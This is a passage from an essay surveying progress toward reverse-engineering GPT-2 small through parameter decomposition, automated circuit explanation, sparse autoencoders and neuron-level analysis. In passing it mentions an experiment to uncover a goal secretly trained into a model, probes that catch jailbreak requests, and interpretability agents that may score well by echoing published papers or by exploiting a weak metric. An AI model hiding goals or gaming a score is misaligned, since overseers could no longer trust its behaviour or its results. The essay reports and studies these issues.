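*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stayed closer to the original by approximating each of the 48 weight matrices in GPT-2 small's layers as the product of two sparse ones. With all 48 replaced, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the remaining weights reduced it to 3.44, about the same as that of a sparse model trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. But that training rewarded good predictions, not fidelity to GPT-2, so it may have improved the model by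 changing how it works.

### Splitting the weights

Parameter decomposition leaves the model as it is and tries to divide its weights into meaningful pieces. A weight matrix W turns one list of numbers into another, and the method rewrites it as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece detects one pattern in the input (v) and writes one pattern to the output (u). There are infinitely many ways to write such a sum. The method looks for one in which only a few pieces matter for any given input and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output. The second requirement is meant to catch pieces that seem unnecessary only because they cancel each other out.

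Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied this to a whole language model for the first time, though not to GPT-2. Their model had four layers and 67 million parameters. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. They also used their understanding of the pieces to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

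The table shows the model's loss with different pieces in place, and the share of the original training compute the model had used when it reached the same loss.

| Pieces in place | Loss | Share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, plus random amounts of the others | 2.84 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94–3.02 | 8–12% |

The last row matters most because it shows how well the model does with only the pieces deemed necessary in the explanation. The result is an achievement for a whole model. Gao's earlier replacement in GPT-4 recovered 10% for just one layer, although Bushnaq and colleagues warn against comparing such figures across models. But it is still far from a full explanation. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most harmful way to remove supposedly unneeded pieces, a short search found removals that did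 moderate damage, and a longer one found removals that completely ruined the output.

In September 2026, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) extended the approach to all of GPT-2 small's layers in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They split the model's 72 weight matrices (counting some of the attention matrices separately) into 442,368 pieces, each tied to a feature in the model's activations. They found pieces matching several steps of the indirect-object circuit, including duplicate detection and S-inhibition. Deleting one pair of pieces from the weights largely suppressed the attention pattern of an S-inhibition head, which is good evidence that the pair does what they think it does.

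This is probably the closest anyone has come to a parts list for GPT-2, but it doesn't yet explain the model. Cao and colleagues admit that some pieces are too coarse and that they only partly understand several others. For example, one piece responds to the token after any name, when the circuit needs the token after "John". They also knew in advance which heads to look in. They dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. On the one GPT-2 matrix where they compared the two methods, their pieces were easier to interpret than those from the stricter method, but the pieces have passed a weaker test.

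### Can AI agents finish the job?

Computers already do much of the search for circuits. Early researchers removed parts one at a time, which is slow because a model has many connections. Newer algorithms use a few runs of the model to estimate the effect of removing each connection. Mueller and colleagues scored such algorithms by how far their circuits fell short of matching the full model, averaged over many circuit sizes, so a perfect score is 0. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, random circuits scored 0.75, testing each connection directly scored 0.02, and the best fast methods scored 0.03. Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark improved results further by combining several methods, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025).

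Finding the important connections is nearly a solved problem for tasks that someone has already defined. Explaining what those connections do still largely requires human analysis, according to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for this step.

AI agents are starting to do this too. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes an agent that designs its own experiments and revises its hypotheses as results come in. On six circuit tasks from earlier research, its explanations appeared competitive with those of human experts. The underlying models have improved since that result in March.

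The agent may have only appeared to do well. Its score came from comparing its answers with published ones, and a language model that has read the published papers can repeat their conclusions without discovering anything. GPT-2 is especially unsuitable for this kind of test because its circuits are so well known. Agreement with experts is also a poor standard when the experts' own circuits fail strict tests. The same researchers propose scoring the agent on whether the components it groups together function alike, but they call this only a first step.

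The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that current interpretability tools give agents no clear gains. Some agents just observe the model's behaviour instead. Gao and colleagues suspect that progress in automation depends on better basic units for describing models, which sparse circuits might provide.

The main obstacle to fully reverse-engineering GPT-2 by 2030 is probably the lack of an automatic score that rewards only correct explanations, rather than the amount of labour. At an hour each, examining 442,368 pieces would take one person about 250 working years, which is far too long for a small research group but feasible for a large number of agents. GPT-2 small also takes so little compute to run that agents could test millions of hypotheses on it. At that scale, they would quickly find the loopholes in a weak score. Causal scrubbing with a limit on the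 explanation's length is one candidate for a stronger one.

If researchers agree on a good way to score explanations in the next year or two, AI could make very fast progress, and the slow improvement of circuits since 2022 would be a poor guide to later progress. But a good scoring method can't guarantee that a short explanation exists. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description", and nobody has shown that GPT-2 is simple enough to avoid this problem.

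## Did sparse autoencoders bring a solution closer?

A circuit shows which heads and MLPs matter for a task, but not what the hundreds of numbers passing between them represent. In 2023 many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features. Researchers have used SAEs to find many features in GPT-2 small, but the features don't fully reproduce the original activations. By late 2026 several researchers were arguing that the field should go back to studying neurons.

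### More features than neurons

Neurons are the obvious units to study, but many respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. It does this by giving each feature its own direction, a pattern spread across many neurons.

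GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so it has room for only 768 directions at exact right angles to each other, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. Two directions chosen at random typically overlap by about 1/√768 ≈ 0.036, where 1 means identical. When a later part of the model reads one feature, every other active feature therefore adds a little noise. With 40 others active at the same strength, the noise is typically √40 × 0.036 ≈ 0.23 of the signal, which the model can tolerate. With 400 it is about 0.72, so superposition works only if few features are active at once.

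SAEs rely on the same assumption to separate the features again. Researchers record the model's activations as it processes ordinary text, then train the SAE on them.

1. The encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths. Feature i gets the strength fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ), which should be zero for most features.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activations from the features that remain: x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, with length 1.

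Training adjusts all these numbers except the strengths, which follow from them, to minimise

SAE loss = |x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of features, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers don't specify the features in advance. They work out what each one means after training, by reading the texts on which it is active and by forcing it on or off to see how the model's predictions change. Neither term in the loss measures whether a person can understand the features.

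### From one layer to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic started with a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096. One of its features responded to DNA sequences, another to Arabic script. A rater scored samples of features and neurons for interpretability without knowing which were which. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't guess what it represented, while the median feature sample scored 12 out of 14. Replacing the MLP's activations with the SAE's reconstruction recovered 79% of the loss, and the largest dictionary recovered 94.5%.

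The next year, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. However, 65% of the largest dictionary's features were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. In a 2026 posting of the paper, the researchers say they are probably still "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature. They expect finding them all with current methods would take more computing power than training the model did.

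In work published in 2024, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-4 and on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, which neither of the earlier results covers. They replaced the penalty on feature strengths with a rule that keeps only the k strongest features on each token. Other changes to the training reduced dead features to 7% of the 16 million in the largest GPT-4 dictionary.

They also tested explanations of the features in GPT-2 small. A program described each feature as a set of short phrases with gaps. The researchers used these descriptions to simulate the features' activations, then ran the rest of GPT-2 on the simulated activations. The descriptions explained more of the model than bigrams, the statistics of which token tends to follow which. Bigrams are an easy baseline to beat, but the test is strict because a vague description produces wrong activations. Under an earlier scoring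 method, the explanation "stop" scored highly for a feature that was active only on "don't stop" and "can't stop".

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The main criticism of SAEs is that models get much worse at prediction when an SAE's reconstruction replaces their activations. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs at a single layer usually reduces a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Tracing a circuit through features requires SAEs at several layers, which could make predictions even worse. In reply, Leo Gao basically agreed, and suggested also scoring SAEs on whether people can write accurate explanations of their features. Nanda agreed too, though he said that converting the drop in performance into compute is hard to do well, and guessed that SAEs could be useful despite their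 errors.

Larger dictionaries help, but slowly. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) gives results for eight dictionaries trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small. The smallest, with 768 features, recovered 91.5% of the loss, and the largest, with 98,304, recovered 98.0%. The last doubling in size added only 0.2 percentage points, about a tenth of the remaining gap. If each further doubling also closed a tenth of the remaining gap, halving it would take about seven more doublings, or over 12 million features. A sparse autoencoder of that size would have about 19 billion parameters, more than 150 times as many as GPT-2 small, and would cover only one layer. This extrapolation may be too pessimistic, since all eight dictionaries were trained on the same amount of data and the larger ones might improve with more.

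An SAE's features can't explain the parts of GPT-2 that its reconstruction misses, however clear each feature is. Nanda may still be right that an imperfect SAE is useful.

### Are these the model's own features?

The list of features also depends on the size of the dictionary. In the one-layer model, the smallest dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer files as strings of letters and digits. The 4,096-feature dictionary had three: one mostly for letters, one mostly for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. Larger dictionaries had even more base64 features.

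Bricken and colleagues suggested that there is an ideal list of very specific features, and that smaller dictionaries give a useful summary of it. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* disputes this. Small dictionaries miss some features, and features from large ones often break down into simpler parts, so no size gives a definitive list. Researchers could still explain GPT-2, since they could describe it at several levels of detail, but they can't measure progress by counting the features they have found.

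Absorption is a more serious problem because it makes features misleading. Suppose a model represents "animal" and "lion" as directions at right angles, and both are present with strength 1 whenever the text mentions a lion. An SAE with a separate feature for each incurs a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 on such text. If its "lion" feature instead points halfway between the two directions, that feature alone can reconstruct the same activations with a penalty of √2 ≈ 1.41. Training therefore favours an "animal" feature that does not activate for lions, and anyone using it to detect animals would miss lions. Researchers have found this problem in features for a word's first letter, which failed to activate on some words starting with that letter. Newer designs that train small and large dictionaries together reduce the problem.

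An SAE might also find patterns in the text that have little to do with what the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled their model's weights and trained an SAE on the result. Many of its features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make sense of most of the others, so they concluded that the original features reflected something the model had learned. Other researchers later repeated the test on larger models and found that the usual summary scores were often similar for SAEs trained on real models and SAEs trained on random ones. One possible reason is that text has many sparse features, which even a random network mostly preserves.

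The two findings are compatible. Some features clearly come from learned computation, but a good average score doesn't show that most of them do. Forcing a feature on and checking its effect on the output gives better evidence, because the SAE's training never uses that information.

### Losing to simpler methods

In May 2024, shortly before Templeton and colleagues published their paper, Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT, listed ten things it might do and gave each a probability. He was almost sure that it would show people judging features by eye (99%) and changing the model's behaviour with hand-picked features (95%), and he thought it would probably include a hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task (80%). The other seven were more ambitious, and he gave each between 5% and 25%. The least likely included finding and fixing a bug that didn't appear in the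 SAE's training data. The paper did only the first three, slightly fewer than the 3.74 he expected based on the sum of his probabilities, and he called it somewhat overhyped.

Manifold's *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen* would resolve YES if the field as a whole achieved eight of the ten by 26 May 2025 with a model about as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. It had 18 traders and resolved NO in June. This was unsurprising, since Casper's probabilities, if independent, imply less than one chance in a thousand of eight successes, although he gave them for a single paper, not a year of research.

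Later in 2024 Casper made new predictions about the next big SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A member of DeepMind's team objected that the outcome would depend on how researchers divided their results into papers, and recommended predicting what would happen by a given date. Nanda had already opened a market like that, on whether SAEs or similar techniques would beat standard methods at a practical task within a year. It stood at 63%, which Casper thought surprisingly low.

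Nanda's own team at DeepMind then got a discouraging result. It compared SAEs with probes, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activations, at detecting harmful requests in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). The probes caught almost all the harmful requests, and the SAE-based classifiers did worse on jailbreaks unlike those in the training data. In March 2025 the team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nanda described himself as "a big convert to probes".

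SAEs do better when researchers don't know in advance what they are looking for. In an Anthropic experiment that Nanda praised in the same interview, several teams tried to find a goal that other researchers had secretly trained into a model. One of the teams with an SAE won easily. Templeton and colleagues also found that when they had only a few examples of a concept, SAE features were easier to interpret than directions calculated from the same examples and usually better at changing the model's behaviour.

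For reverse-engineering GPT-2, these comparisons with probes matter less than the reconstruction errors. A probe can detect harmful requests perfectly without explaining how the model works, so the fact that probes outperform SAEs doesn't show that SAEs explain models badly.

### From lists of features to steps

Even a perfect list of features would show what GPT-2 represents but not how it computes one feature from others. Templeton and colleagues took a first step towards tracing such computations in Claude 3 Sonnet, which they asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They switched off features one at a time to see which contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento". The top five represented Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The California feature was only the 97th most active on the prompt, so they would have missed it if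 they had looked only at the most active features. They admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked.

In 2025 Anthropic built on this approach using transcoders. An SAE reconstructs the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, so the transcoder's features can stand in for the MLP's computation. Researchers can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the model's prediction. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of a model naming the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which combines with "capital" to produce "Austin".

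This method, which Goodfire tested on GPT-2 small, comes much closer to reverse-engineering. But each graph covers one prompt, and Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The original graphs also took the attention patterns as given, without explaining why a head draws on one token and not another. They would therefore omit much of what the indirect-object circuit explains.

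### Back to neurons

If neurons are easier to understand than researchers thought in 2023, much of this machinery may be unnecessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The paper also traced a circuit for the city, state and capital problem.

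In October 2026, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, went further and argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for famous examples of confusing neurons. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many apparently unrelated jobs grew out of one another. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentage depends on how strictly one defines a single job.

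*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), published the following month, provides more precise evidence. The researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote a description of each neuron they studied. A second model could use these descriptions to tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, though using random text as the alternatives made the task easier. Using descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching it off. This is impressive for single neurons, but errors could add up if someone simulated thousands together.

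*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggests that neurons had looked confusing because earlier researchers mostly studied what activates a neuron, not what it adds to the output. In the open model Llama-3.1-8B, one neuron responds to prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. These prompts have little in common, but in both cases the neuron makes "John" a more likely output. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), reports that using neurons to change models' behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

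None of these results is about GPT-2. The best-known attempt to describe its neurons is a 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started. It covered the largest GPT-2, and by its most generous measure only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Cammarata credits both better tools and newer models for the improvement since then. GPT-2's neurons should now be readable if the tools made most of the difference, but they may not be if the newer models did, because GPT-2 has an older design. Testing this on GPT-2 small would take fairly little compute.

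Understanding each neuron would not by itself explain how the neurons work together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons and the largest 21.5%, although the largest needed about twenty times as many in total. If GPT-2 small is like the smallest Gemma, it would need about 14,000 of its 36,864 neurons on each token, and a readable description of each one would not add up to a short explanation of the prediction.

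### Amodei's optimism and Nanda's doubts

In 2025 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic was "on the verge of cracking interpretability in a big way". He said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years there would be an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models. Anthropic aimed to detect most problems reliably by 2027. Amodei cited the discovery of over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a figure that appears to include about 22 million dead ones. He thought even a small model might have a billion or more concepts.

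Nanda reached nearly the opposite conclusion about full understanding in his interview the same year. He had once hoped to understand everything important in a model, but said this "hasn't really panned out" because models are too messy. He no longer expected interpretability to guarantee that a model isn't deceptive. He still supported the field, though he had once seen a low chance that it would be an incredibly big deal and now saw a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* takes the same position.

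Amodei and Nanda disagree less than they seem to. Amodei predicted a tool for finding faults, and Nanda also expects interpretability to help find them. A doctor can use an MRI scan to find a tumour without knowing how the brain works, and Anthropic could likewise meet its 2027 goal while much of GPT-2 remained unexplained.
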